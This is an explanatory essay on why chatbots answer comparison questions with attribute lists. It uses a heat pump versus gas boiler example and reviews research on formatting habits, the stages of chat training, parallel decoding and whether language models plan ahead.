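# Why Chatbots Answer Comparison Questions with Attribute Lists

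## Two ways to answer a comparison, and how a chatbot writes either

A chatbot answers typed requests using a language model, a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. When asked to compare two things, it often replies with an attribute list, a set of bullets or a table in which each labelled entry gives a short value or description for one attribute. A person might instead answer in connected prose, which states how the points relate (using words like "because", "unless" and "so") and which of them matters more. One proposed cause of the chatbot's habit is that the model writes a small piece of text at a time, from left to right. Another is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which may teach it formatting habits. Neither explanation would settle whether the list is a worse answer.

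### A heat pump or a gas boiler

Suppose a British homeowner types "heat pump or gas boiler for my house?" A gas boiler burns gas to warm the water in the radiators. A heat pump uses electricity to move heat from the outside air into the building, much as a fridge moves heat out of its interior. An attribute list for the heat pump, as against the boiler, might look like this:

- **Running cost:** lower
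- **Installation cost:** higher
- **Efficiency:** 3 to 4 units of heat per unit of electricity, against 0.9 per unit of gas
- **Carbon emissions:** about 85% lower
- **Insulation:** recommended

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired heavy users of chatbots to pick out AI-written articles and compiled a guide from their explanations. The guide's description of a typical AI list matches this pattern: a bold header for each bullet, a colon, then a description. In connected prose the answer might run:

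> The insulation and radiators are the first things to check, because they decide the running cost. As the house stands, a heat pump will probably give about three units of heat per unit of electricity, which at your prices makes it more expensive to run than a new boiler. If better insulation gets it to four, the heat pump becomes cheaper to run, but the saving is small compared with the extra cost of installing it. So gas is the better choice unless you are insulating anyway or care more about emissions than money.

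Both answers are invented, and so are the prices they use, 24p per kilowatt-hour (kWh, the unit on a British energy bill) for electricity and 6p for gas. A heat pump that delivers 3 units of heat for each unit of electricity produces heat at 24 ÷ 3 = 8p per unit. A boiler that turns 90% of the energy in the gas into useful heat does so at 6 ÷ 0.9 = 6.7p, which is cheaper. If better insulation raises the heat pump's efficiency from 3 to 4, its heat costs 24 ÷ 4 = 6p, and it becomes the cheaper option. In general, the heat pump is cheaper to run when its efficiency exceeds the boiler's efficiency times the ratio of the electricity price to the gas price. At these prices, that threshold is 0.9 × 24 ÷ 6 = 3.6. "Running cost: lower" is therefore true only after the insulation work, but the reader can't tell from the entry that it depends on another one four lines down.

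A well-insulated house loses heat slowly, so its radiators can keep it warm with cooler water, and a heat pump works more efficiently the less it has to raise the temperature. In OpenEnergyMonitor's *Low flow temperature = High performance*, measured efficiency is typically about 3.4 when the water averages 40°C, 3.9 at 35°C and 4.4 at 30°C. At that rate, going from 3 to 4 takes water about ten degrees cooler. That is a large drop to get from insulation alone, and Woollard and Sissons, in *Insulation impact*, call insulation's effect on efficiency fairly small compared with the design of the system and the size of the radiators. Efficiency does vary between real installations by about as much as in the example, though. Smith, in *Bridging the heat pump efficiency divide*, reports an average of 3.86 among well-run systems and 2.81 in a wider British trial.

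The result also depends on energy prices. The table below repeats the calculation with average capped rates for Great Britain. The spring rates come from Be Clever With Your Cash's *The average household will pay £1,723 a year*, and the current rates from the energy regulator Ofgem's *Changes to energy price cap between 1 October and 31 December 2026*. The rates for early 2027 come from Energy Saving Desk's *UK Energy Price Cap Winter 2026/27* (2026).

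| Electricity and gas price per kWh | Heat pump at 3 | Heat pump at 4 | Boiler at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative: 24p and 6p | 8.0p | 6.0p | 6.7p |
| April to June 2026: 24.67p and 5.74p | 8.2p | 6.2p | 6.4p |
| October to December 2026: 26.32p and 7.97p | 8.8p | 6.6p | 8.9p |
| January to March 2027: 32.69p and 10.96p | 10.9p | 8.2p | 12.2p |

In spring 2026, as in the invented case, which appliance was cheaper depended on the heat pump's efficiency. At current rates, a heat pump with an efficiency of 3 is already cheaper than the boiler by about a tenth of a penny, and from January it is clearly cheaper. So the result at 24p and 6p is an illustration and would be poor advice for this winter. A grid can evidently show a dependence too, if the condition has its own column.

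In a single week of January 2026, a chatbot could have found published sources for both "Running cost: lower" and "Running cost: higher" for heat pumps. Several British newspapers covered a report that called heat pumps "more expensive" to run. Evans (2026), in *Factcheck*, calculated that on a standard tariff a heat pump with an efficiency of 3.9 would cut a typical household's annual bill by nearly £200, while one as inefficient as those in the oldest trials could add as much as £200. The report also assumed a 90% efficient boiler, although 85% is more typical of real homes, and a household that keeps paying the daily charge for a gas connection. That charge is about £108 a year at Ofgem's current average of 29.68p a day, and a household avoids it only if nothing else in the home burns gas.

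### What a comparison can ask for

Someone who asks for a comparison may want the facts side by side, how those facts relate to each other, how much each fact matters to them, or a verdict. Sometimes the facts are enough. A buyer checking whether either of two boilers fits a cupboard only needs two sets of dimensions, which would be harder to find in a paragraph. An attribute list suits such facts because each entry makes sense without the others.

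Relations are harder to fit into short entries, since a statement such as "insulation changes the running cost" belongs under two labels at once. The weight of each attribute depends on facts about the user, which a list of the appliances' attributes doesn't include. Nesta, a British innovation agency, distinguishes the electricity-to-gas price ratio at which a heat pump and a boiler cost the same to run from the lower ratio at which they cost the same over their lifetimes, including installation. For a heat pump installed in 2026, it recommends that the government aim for a ratio of 2.9 or lower. A homeowner who pays for the installation needs the lifetime figure, while a tenant whose landlord pays can look at the running cost alone. A writer can add a one-line verdict to a list ("Best option: gas boiler") without giving the relations and weights needed to justify it.

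*Argument-Based Comparative Question Answering Evaluation Benchmark* (Nikishina, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) defines a good answer as one that helps the user decide between two objects by comparing several relevant aspects, and turns this definition into 15 criteria worth 19 points. An answer earns points for naming aspects and describing them, loses one if "some aspects mix with others", and gets nothing for its final choice if a "lengthy justification" comes with it. An answer that ties insulation to running cost in one sentence therefore risks losing a point, which it could avoid by listing the two separately.

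Their sample answer compares the Nintendo DS, a handheld games console, with the PlayStation 3, which plugs into a television. Five bullets cover graphics, games, online features, portability and controllers. The DS wins on portability, but the answer ends by choosing "PS3" without giving a reason. The worked scoring still gives full marks both for making an explicit choice and for drawing it from the points above. Someone who mostly plays on the train would need the missing explanation of how those points led to the PS3. One team's scoring scheme is little evidence of what users in general want, but this one was meant to reward helping someone decide, and it largely checks for headings.

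### Layout, terseness and missing reasoning

A list can express relations and weights if its entries are long enough. The first entry of the heating list could read: "Running cost: lower only if the heat pump delivers more than 3.6 units of heat per unit of electricity, so see to the insulation and radiators first; otherwise the boiler is cheaper." This labelled entry contains a condition, a consequence and advice. People do write bullets like this. In one from CaCHE, a British housing research centre, a heat pump has the advantage if electricity costs no more than three times as much as gas and the heat pump reaches an efficiency of 3. A bulleted list in Which?'s *Air source heat pump costs and savings* sets out what the payback time depends on, including the old heating system and whether the buyer gets a grant.

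People who complain about "bullet points" tend to mix up three properties, any of which can occur without the others. Layout is how the text is arranged on the page. Terseness is using few words for each point. Missing reasoning means the answer leaves out what the user needs to know about how the points relate, how much each one matters, and what supports it.

An answer written in prose can still be an attribute list. In 2025 Anthropic instructed its Claude models to write lists as sentences, on the pattern "some things include: x, y, and z" (*System prompts*). For the heating question, this pattern gives "differences include running cost, installation cost and efficiency", which is the same list without bullets. Nikishina and colleagues reprint a paragraph on Microsoft and Sony written by an older, small model. The paragraph joins about twenty borrowed arguments with "additionally" and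 "however", rarely relates one to another, and ends by leaving the matter to personal opinion.

Neither length nor layout guarantees that an answer makes the comparison. In another of their examples, the model Mixtral was asked to compare Dell and IBM on processor power, using a heading for each aspect. It wrote a long introduction and nested bullets on product range, target market and strengths, barely mentioned processors, and concluded "Tie". The human scorer gave it no credit for drawing a conclusion from the body of the answer. A short answer can still contain the most important relation, as "insulate first, otherwise gas is cheaper" does in six words.

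Developers adjust some of these properties separately through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's conversation. *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the previous version's rule, from Fable 5.0, that the model should use lists only when the user asks or the content needs them for clarity, and that each bullet should be at least one or two sentences long. The first half of the rule governs layout, and the second governs terseness. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out another instruction, to keep responses brief, which concerns only length. A model could follow all these instructions and still leave out why insulation changes the running cost. Studies also need to separate these properties, because a bullet count measures layout, and someone has to read the answer's content to tell whether it includes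 the reasoning.

### How the text gets written

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Common words are usually one token and rarer words several. The Associated Press articles that Russell and colleagues collected averaged 676 words and 860 tokens, or about five tokens for every four words.

Chatbots usually write by autoregressive generation. Given the request, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, generally one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. This method never changes an earlier token, so a model that has written "Running cost: lower" and then comes to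 insulation can add a correction but cannot delete "lower".

The model produces layout in the same loop, writing formatting marks as tokens like any others. Chat windows display Markdown, which uses plain-text marks for formatting. A hyphen at the start of a line becomes a bullet, a pair of asterisks on each side of a phrase makes it bold, and vertical bars separate the cells of a table. After "Here is how they compare", a hyphen on the next line starts a list, while the word "Because" starts a paragraph. A Markdown table begins with its header row, so the model chooses the columns before it fills in the cells below.

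Many current models also write hidden reasoning before the answer the user sees. A model could do the sums for 3 and for 4 in that reasoning, find that the result flips, and then write either a careful paragraph or the entry "Running cost: lower". A bare list is therefore weak evidence that the model never worked out the relation, which may appear only in the hidden reasoning.

The model's predictions depend on its training, which comes in stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given the heating question, a base model may continue with an answer, or with three more questions like those homeowners post on a forum. Chat training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train the model to imitate example answers, then optimise it against people's preferences or other rewards. Because people cannot judge every answer the model generates during training,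 developers often train a second model, the reward model, on a sample of human judgments and use its scores to train the assistant. Any bias in those judgments, such as a preference for headings, can pass into the scores and then into the assistant's answers.

### Where the list might come from

The request itself may encourage a table, since two options and several attributes fit naturally into rows and columns, and the word "compare" suggests that layout. If this explains most of the habit, people given the same request should often write lists too, and chatbots should write fewer lists when the question is structured differently.

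Writing one word at a time may lead chatbots to favour lists. A short entry depends little on the entries before it and barely limits what can follow, whereas a sentence that opens with "unless" requires the model to anticipate, at least roughly, a consequence it hasn't written yet. After two bullets, a third also becomes a likely continuation. However, people also speak one word at a time and still use "unless", and a model that has written hidden reasoning has had a chance to plan its answer.

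Chatbots may write attribute lists because their training text contains them. Shops, review sites and technical manuals print specification tables and lists of pros and cons, and a model that learns to predict such pages learns to produce them. Alternatively, the people and programs that grade answers during chat training may reward the look of a list, whatever its content. Optimisation would then make lists more common than they were in the text the model first learned from.

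These explanations could all be true at once. Comparison pages might supply the pattern, the request might trigger it, and chat training might make it the usual form instead of an occasional one. The stage of training at which the lists appear helps show which of these causes contribute. If a base model already writes them, the habit cannot have started with the graders. Left-to-right writing can't fully explain lists that appear only after chat training, because the base model also wrote from left to right.

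## How common the lists are, and when in training they appear

Early versions of ChatGPT already wrote many lists. In *APAR*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found lists in about 32% of the responses and 58% of the conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations shared by users. They were looking for text that a model could write in parallel to save time, and lists were suitable because the details of an item usually depend only on its own opening phrase. These figures may not be typical of ChatGPT's responses, since users chose which conversations to share, and they cover all kinds of requests, not only comparisons.

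Newer collections cover far more models. On Compar:IA, a site run by the French government, users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) counted the list items in the answers from 137,293 of these votes, across 116 models. They call Mistral Large and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b heavy formatters and describe several other models as more concise. Longer answers also tended to contain more lists and more bold text, so a rise in list items may only reflect longer answers.

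### What a list count includes

A count of lists includes cooking steps and gift ideas as well as attribute lists. The pattern of bold header, colon and description is closer to an attribute list. The evidence that this pattern is typical of AI comes from the five experts who supplied the clues for the guide by Russell and colleagues. Their majority verdict on whether AI wrote an article was wrong for only one of 300. But the guide gives no frequency for the pattern, and the AI text the experts read was magazine and newspaper articles written to a set length, not chat answers.

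The same pattern does appear in chat. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reprints ChatGPT's answer to a user who wanted a substitute for the Brie in a beef and apple recipe. The answer has five numbered entries, each with the name of a cheese in bold, a colon and a description. This is close to a comparison request, since the user has to choose one of the five. The entry for goat cheese starts "If you prefer a tangier option", which ties an attribute to the user's taste, but a program that counted bold labels would treat it the same as an entry that said "Flavour: tangy".

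A Markdown count also misses lists written as sentences. The experts in Russell and colleagues' study mentioned sentence structure in 35.9% of their explanations, and one pattern they had in mind was AI's habit of always naming three things in a row.

The lack of data on tables is a bigger gap, because a table is an obvious way to answer a comparison question. The ShareGPT figures cover numbered and bulleted lists, and the formatting measures in the French study cover headings, lists, bold text, code blocks and emoji. A model that answered every comparison with only a table would have a list rate of zero. Models seem to differ in how much they use tables. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a language model compared the outputs of two versions of a model and reported, among other differences, that the "preview" version used more tables "for enhanced readability,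 comparison, and clarity".

### How much depends on the question

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on the same prompts. Fifteen are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. They come from five families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), with one release from each per year from 2024 to 2026. The other three are lightweight versions of DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT.

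The team took 300 open-ended English prompts from a collection based on real chat logs and removed any instructions about style or format, such as "write in bullet points". They discarded irrelevant or incomplete answers and any that contained leaked reasoning, which left 279 prompts with at least 30 usable answers from every model. They compared the answers on 25 measures covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style.

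One of these measures, list use, records whether an answer contains at least one list item. Two answers are at distance 0 if both have a list or neither does, and at distance 1 otherwise, so the average distance is the share of pairs in which only one answer has a list. The study measures headings and emphasis the same way. None of the 25 measures covers tables.

| Pairs of answers | Differ on having a list | Differ on having a heading | Differ on having bold or italics |
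|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | 7.2% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Different models, same prompt | 16.1% | 40.4% | 23.5% |
| Random prompts and models | 36.8% | 50.7% | 32.7% |

Two random answers differ on list use 36.8% of the time. If they answer the same prompt, this falls to 16.1%, even when they come from different models, so whether a list appears depends a lot on the prompt. But two models answering the same prompt still differ on headings 40.4% of the time, not much less than two random answers do. Using headings looks like the house style of particular models, whereas models from different companies tend to use lists for the same prompts.

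This fits the idea that the request itself calls for a list, but the prompts varied widely, from "Show me a joke?" and "Write a poem about a man" to "How to manage a classroom effectively?". Much of the agreement may only mean that no model writes a joke as bullets and most use bullets for advice. The agreement doesn't show how much differences in wording between factual questions matter.

The yes-or-no measure is also coarse. The paper opens with two answers to a question about linear graphs, which are points joined in a row. One is a long reference sheet with headings and entries such as "Number of Edges (m): 3". The other is mostly plain sentences around a few short bullets. Both contain a list, so they match on list use, yet all three raters gave the pair the lowest possible score for similarity of form. Over 90 pairs of answers, though, the measure tracked people's judgments of form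 more closely than any of the other 24 measures, with a correlation of 0.59.

Qiu and colleagues report these differences between answers, not the share of answers that contain a list, but the bottom row of the table allows a rough estimate of that share. If a share *p* of all answers contain a list, two answers picked at random will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.368 gives two solutions, about 76% and about 24%. The same calculation puts headings in roughly half of the answers. If only 24% had lists, at least a quarter of all answers would have a heading and no list. That seems like a lot, even though a model may format the titles of stories and poems as headings, so 76% is probably right. It would be more than double the ShareGPT figure, but the prompts and models are different, so the gap is weak evidence that lists have become more common.

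Between 2024 and 2026, the difference between models in list use shrank by 39.8%. This figure covers only the fifteen open-weight models and compares each year's five releases with one another. The difference in list items per 100 words shrank by 21.1%. Over the same period, differences in answer length grew, and differences in heading use showed no clear change.

The 39.8% could equally reflect a rise or a fall in list use. Suppose two models each use a list in 80% of their answers, independently of each other. They will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If both rise to 90%, they will differ 18% of the time. The same drop from 32% to 18% occurs if both models fall from 20% to 10%. The models could also have kept their overall rates and come to agree more about which prompts need a list. If the 76% estimate is right, a rise is more plausible than a fall towards zero, but the estimate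 pools all the years, so it can't show which way the rate moved.

The models also changed in other ways over those years. Qiu and colleagues could not hold size or architecture constant between releases, and they present the trends as descriptive. Most of the models are small compared with the ones behind popular chatbots. The team switched off hidden reasoning in models that could write it. A chat product also adds its own standing instructions, which may cover when to use lists, so its users may see more or fewer lists than the study found.

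### Before and after chat training

Sun and colleagues studied whether a program can tell which model wrote a text, but their work also provides some evidence on whether base models already write lists. They trained a classifier on 10,000 texts from each model and tested it on 1,000 more, separately for three groups: five commercial chatbots (versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek from around the end of 2024), four smaller chat-trained models, and the base versions of those four.

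In one test, they kept only the formatting marks (for bold, italics, headings, numbered items, bullets and code blocks) and replaced all the other text with "xxx".

| Models to tell apart | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy with the full text | Accuracy with formatting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five commercial chatbots | 20% | 97.1% | 73.1% |
| Four chat-trained models | 25% | 96.3% | 77.7% |
| Base versions of those four | 25% | 87.3% | 38.5% |

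After chat training, the formatting is enough to identify the model about three times in four. ChatGPT, for instance, often put the key point of each numbered item in bold, while Claude wrote many answers with no bold text or headings. Formatting helps much less with base models. Sun and colleagues think this is because base models mostly write plain text.

That is a reasonable reading, but the classifier measures how much the models differ, not how much formatting they use. It would also have done badly if all four base models had written the same kind of bulleted list every time. The comparison between base and chat-trained models is also uneven, because the chat-trained models answered requests from a set of dialogues while the base models continued pieces of web pages. Continuing a news story rarely calls for a list, whatever the same model would write in answer to a question about heat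 pumps.

The settings also differed. To keep the base models from repeating themselves, the team applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. This would tend to discourage lists, because every bullet after the first repeats the same mark. The penalty therefore accounts for some of the plain text, but probably not all of it, since it was mild and also applied to ordinary words.

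Qiu and colleagues dealt with the mismatch in tasks by giving base and chat-trained models the same prompts. They followed OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have published a copy of the model from each stage of training. A base model may not answer a bare question, so the team put three example questions with answers before each prompt. Because a base model also copies the examples' formatting, the team ran one version with the formatting marks left in the examples and one with them removed.

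The examples affected how many answers were usable, as well as their layout. With formatted examples, the team discarded about 9% of each base model's answers as irrelevant, incomplete or garbled. With plain examples, they discarded 24% for OLMo 3's base model and 18% for Tülu 3's, compared with less than 4% for most chat-trained models. They use the base models only as a reference point and draw their conclusions from the later stages, for which 263 prompts had enough usable answers.

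The developers first trained both models to imitate example answers, then trained them on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better, and finally rewarded them for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. Many of the differences between OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 in layout and stock phrases became pronounced at the imitation stage. By the end of training, they differed even more in their use of headings and in how they opened and closed their answers, but they had become more alike in the number of list items per 100 words.

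For lists, the study again reports how far apart the two models are, not how often each uses them. The shrinking difference could therefore mean that training on preferences and rewards pushed both models towards lists, or that it pushed both away from them. The models acquired much of their individual style during the imitation stage, but we can't tell from this whether they also acquired lists then.

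Sun and colleagues ran an experiment that gets closer to a cause. They trained two base models, Llama and Gemma, to imitate the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. The classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also did the reverse and trained one base model, Qwen, on answers from the chat-trained Llama and, separately, on answers from the chat-trained Gemma. The classifier told the two resulting models apart 98.9% of the time. Both started from the same base model, so the difference must have come from the example answers.

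This experiment tests lists only indirectly, because it used the full text and word choice alone identifies most models. Still, a model that can pick up another model's vocabulary from examples would probably pick up its bullets too. Imitation alone is probably enough to make a model write lists habitually, if the examples are full of them.

Graders may still contribute to the habit, because the examples in this experiment came from models that had already completed chat training. If one company's graders reward lists, its chatbot will write more of them, and another company that trains on that chatbot's answers will get the same habit even if its own graders never rewarded lists. There is some evidence that chatbots resemble one another in this way. When Sun and colleagues ran Grok's answers through a classifier that hadn't been trained on Grok, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. The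 classifier had only five models to choose from, so this shows that ChatGPT was the closest match among them. It doesn't show that xAI, the company behind Grok, trained on ChatGPT's answers, since similar sources of training text could produce the same result.

### Counting the answers to comparison questions

All of these figures mix comparisons with other requests. Qiu and colleagues' prompts include a few comparisons, such as "Are static types better than dynamic types?" and one that begins "Linux vs. Windows", but none of their six prompt categories is specifically for comparisons. Both of those prompts are in the same category as "What is the best feeling in the world?". The rate of lists for comparison requests could be much higher than the overall rate, especially if tables count as lists.

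Measuring how often chatbots answer comparison questions with attribute lists would take several hundred real comparison requests, with any instructions about format removed. For a single model, about 400 different questions would give the rate to within five percentage points. Repeating a smaller set of questions many times would work less well, because a model's two answers to the same prompt match in whether they use a list about 93% of the time.

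A count of attribute lists would have to include tables and separate labelled entries from steps and other bullets. Someone would also have to check the answers for missing reasoning. Two people should code a sample independently, since they may disagree about what counts as a reason.

Even a very high rate of attribute lists would not show what causes them. ShareGPT holds conversations that early ChatGPT users chose to share, the French data come from people testing models against each other, and Qiu and colleagues used edited prompts and mostly small models. The models, the users and the year all differ between collections, so a rise in the rate from one to the next could come from any of them.

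A better design would give the same comparison questions to people, to base models and to copies of one model saved at each stage of chat training. If people also answered with attribute lists, chat training would probably account for less of the pattern. If lists became much more common after one stage, that stage would be the likely cause. To test whether the example answers used in training produce the lists, a developer could train the same base model twice, once on the usual answers and once on the same answers with the lists rewritten as connected prose, and check whether the second model still wrote lists.

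## What writing one token at a time does and does not explain

The counts don't show how often base models write lists, so left-to-right writing could still be part of the cause. It could also work together with chat training by making lists easy to teach.

Suppose *x* is the request and *y* is the answer, made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. An autoregressive model writes that answer with probability

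*p*(*y* | *x*) = ∏ₜ *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∏ₜ means multiplying the terms for every position *t*. If a model opens with "Running" 30% of the time, follows it with "cost" 90% of the time and then adds a colon 80% of the time, it starts 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 21.6% of its answers with "Running cost:".

The argument that this favours lists goes as follows:

1. The model can't go back and change a token, so every word is a commitment.
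2. Connected prose often commits the writer to something that isn't there yet, such as the consequence that has to follow "unless".
3. A list entry needs little beyond its own label.
4. So a model that writes this way will tend to write lists.

The conclusion also depends on models tending to write whatever is easiest, but the argument includes no reason why they would. Researchers have tested the other claims, mostly while studying something else.

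### Writing the entries separately

The best evidence that list entries depend little on each other comes from attempts to make chatbots faster. Writing one token after another is slow, so several teams have had a model write different parts of an answer at the same time. This only works well if no part depends on the exact wording of the others.

*Skeleton-of-Thought* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2023) did it with prompts alone. The model first writes a numbered outline, generally three to ten points of three to five words each. For the heating question, the points might be "Running cost usually lower", "Installation cost much higher" and "Good insulation recommended". The software then sends a separate request for each point, all at the same time, asking the model to expand only that point in a sentence or two. Each request contains the question and the whole outline, but not the text being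 written for the other points. When the replies come back, the software joins them in order. The entry on running cost can therefore mention insulation, which is in the outline, but it can't use a figure that the model works out in the insulation entry.

This more than doubled the speed of 8 of the 12 models they tried, with a maximum speed-up of 2.39 times. GPT-4 compared the answers with ordinary ones under two scoring schemes. The outline method won in 45.8% of cases under one scheme and 29.5% under the other, but under both it did at least as well about 60% of the time. Its answers were more diverse and relevant but less coherent. The method did badly on maths, coding, estimation and writing tasks, and Ning and colleagues say it is a poor fit wherever later steps need the details of earlier ones. They added a filter that first uses a model to judge whether the right answer is a list of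 independent points.

Liu and colleagues, who counted ChatGPT's lists in the same line of research, trained models to mark where an answer can be split. The model writes a special token after an entry's label. The software then starts a second thread that fills in the details, while the first thread goes on to the next label. The details of an entry can draw on the labels before it but not on the details of other entries. The models ran twice as fast on one set of test questions and 1.4 times as fast on another, and the overall scores GPT-4 gave their answers changed by no more than about 2%.

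In one of the test sets, Liu and colleagues' models split every answer to common-sense and general questions, but almost none to maths or code questions. This is partly because the researchers kept maths and code out of the examples that taught the models to split. The models seem to have become worse at writing tasks, where scores fell by half a point or more out of ten in all four comparisons, though each comparison had only about ten questions.

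The list items in Liu and colleagues' training data had a number, a short phrase, a colon and then a description, much like those in an attribute list. But the researchers also split ordinary paragraphs, treating the first sentence as the label and the rest as the details, because most chatbot paragraphs open with a summary. A chatbot's paragraphs can apparently be almost as independent of one another as its bullets. Close reasoning makes text hard to write in separate pieces, whatever the layout.

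A comparison usually has some parts that can be written independently and others that depend on them. Jin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Keep a Promise*, built a system for writing this kind of text. The model marks an independent part with its topic and approximate length, and a separate thread writes it. When the model reaches text that depends on those parts, it writes another mark, and the software pauses until they are finished. To find the length of a line segment, for example, one thread extracts the coordinates while another writes out the formula, and the calculation starts once both are finished. An answer about heating could cover installation cost and efficiency in separate threads, then give the recommendation after both are done.

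Researchers trained versions of one model with different balances between speed and quality, and tested them on 805 requests. The most cautious version was 1.21 times as fast as ordinary writing, and its win rate against ordinary answers was 2.2% better. The fastest was 1.93 times as fast, but its win rate was 7.1% worse. Splitting an answer does little harm to quality if the model is selective about what it splits, but more if it isn't.

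Jin (2026), in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, calls the underlying property semantic dependence, meaning which tokens depend on which others. One system in the thesis writes a plan from left to right and then fills in all the planned parts at once. The parts can still influence each other as they form.

Together these results support the claim that a typical list entry needs little beyond its label. They are weaker evidence about comparisons, because the test questions were general and the scores came mostly from models judging whole answers. In the heating example, "Running cost: lower" is easy to write separately, but it is wrong unless the insulation work is done. A judge that didn't know about that condition would have no reason to lower the score. The results also concern what a model doesn't need to see, while an ordinary chatbot writing its fourth bullet can still read the first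 three.

### How far ahead a model looks

Choosing one token at a time doesn't rule out planning. The model does a large amount of computation before each token, and some of that computation can concern words it will write later.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models on artificial tasks. They recorded each model's internal activity as it read the opening text and as it wrote each token after that. They measured how much the earlier activity revealed about the later activity. If the earlier activity reveals a lot about the tenth token, the model has probably done some of the work for that token in advance.

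In one task, the model continued strings that followed the rules of an invented grammar. By ten tokens ahead, the shared information had dropped to about a fifth of its starting value. In another, the model read a jumbled list of connections between points and had to write a route from a start to a goal. The shared information didn't fade in the same way in this task. On short routes, the model's early activity contained more information about the second stop than about the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal. That activity also contained more information about a correct route the model didn't take than about a dead end, 7.6 times as much on short routes and about 1.5 times as much on long ones.

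The models therefore looked ahead when the task required it, even those trained only to predict the next token. The short horizon on the grammar task may mean that there was little to plan, since most tokens depended on their neighbours. A comparison that ends in a verdict is more like the route task, because the verdict determines which reasons are worth giving. But these were small models that had learned one task each, and the study didn't measure how far ahead they look when writing ordinary text.

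In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) studied a model that people use. They count a model as planning a later word only if its internal activity represents that word in advance, and if suppressing that representation changes the next token, changes the words in between and removes the later word from the answer. If the representation has an effect only just before the word appears, they count the model as improvising.

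Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse to rhyme, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They found that the model represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible rhymes before it began the second line, and that suppressing "rabbit" produced a line ending in "habit". In a later test with the same first line, Google's much smaller Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" and showed no sign of planning it. The line still rhymes, so a model can sometimes write a suitable line without planning ahead.

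Gemma planned in 13 of the 60 short programming tasks that it could solve and improvised in 11. The method gave no clear label for the other 36. In one of the 13, the model had to sort a list by the second item in each pair. It wrote a comma because of a "1" that it would need eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed the "1", the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed. Much like "unless", the comma makes sense only because of something that hasn't appeared yet.

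Eight tokens is only about six words, and the verdict in a paragraph about heating may be a hundred words away. Neither study shows a model planning a whole paragraph before it starts, though a model that writes hidden reasoning first doesn't need to.

Nainani and colleagues also compared Gemma before and after chat training. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It often planned too, sometimes towards the wrong token, so chat training seems to have improved an existing ability. If models wrote lists because they couldn't look ahead, that improvement should make lists rarer. Sun and colleagues suspected the reverse, that base models mostly write plain text and the formatting comes later. The evidence counts against explaining lists by an inability to look ahead, but one small model doesn't settle the question.

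### Giving the answer before the reasons

If a model can't revise its text, it should do worse when it has to state a conclusion before working it out. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking Out of Order* with a puzzle in which the model must find a few numbers hidden in a long passage and use them to calculate a formula's result. They asked each model to give either its reasoning or its answer first.

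The researchers included a diffusion model, LLaDA, which doesn't have to write from left to right. It starts with a row of blanks and predicts all of them at once. It keeps the predictions it is most confident about and predicts the rest again, so it can fill in the end of a text before the beginning. They also ran LLaDA with a rule that it fill the blanks strictly from left to right.

| Model and order of writing | Correct with reasoning first | Correct with answer first |
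|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, left to right | 91.8% | 29.4% |
| LLaDA-8B, most confident tokens first | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| LLaDA-8B, strictly left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% |

Giving the answer first reduced Qwen's accuracy by about two thirds and LLaDA's by about a sixth. LLaDA's accuracy fell less because the answer's position in the text didn't determine when the model filled it in. For simple addition, LLaDA filled in the answer after about 10 of its 256 steps. For a formula that also involved multiplication, it did so after about 63 steps, when it had already written some of the reasoning.

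The last row isolates the effect of writing order by making LLaDA write from left to right. Under this rule, LLaDA lost about a quarter of its accuracy, more than with a free order but far less than Qwen did. So the order matters, but something else, probably training, matters too. Another diffusion model, Dream, learned from a left-to-right model and seems to have picked up some of its weakness. On school maths problems, Dream lost about 46% of its accuracy, compared with 67% for Qwen and a few per cent for LLaDA.

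In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) asked models to judge 500 claims as true or false, with the relevant evidence in the prompt. The scores of three models, two of which write from left to right, differed by only 1.5 to 3 points depending on whether the verdict came first or last. One of the left-to-right models did slightly better with the verdict first, but it wrote hidden reasoning, so it could reach a verdict before starting the answer in either case.

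LLaDA settled on its verdict in the first few steps even when asked to write the justification first. When Devasier prevented it from giving a verdict until it had written 90% of the justification, its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%. It had often started with the right verdict, but a faulty justification then led it to a wrong one. When Devasier fixed a wrong verdict in place and had LLaDA write the justification, the justification supported that verdict 56% of the time and contradicted it the rest of the time.

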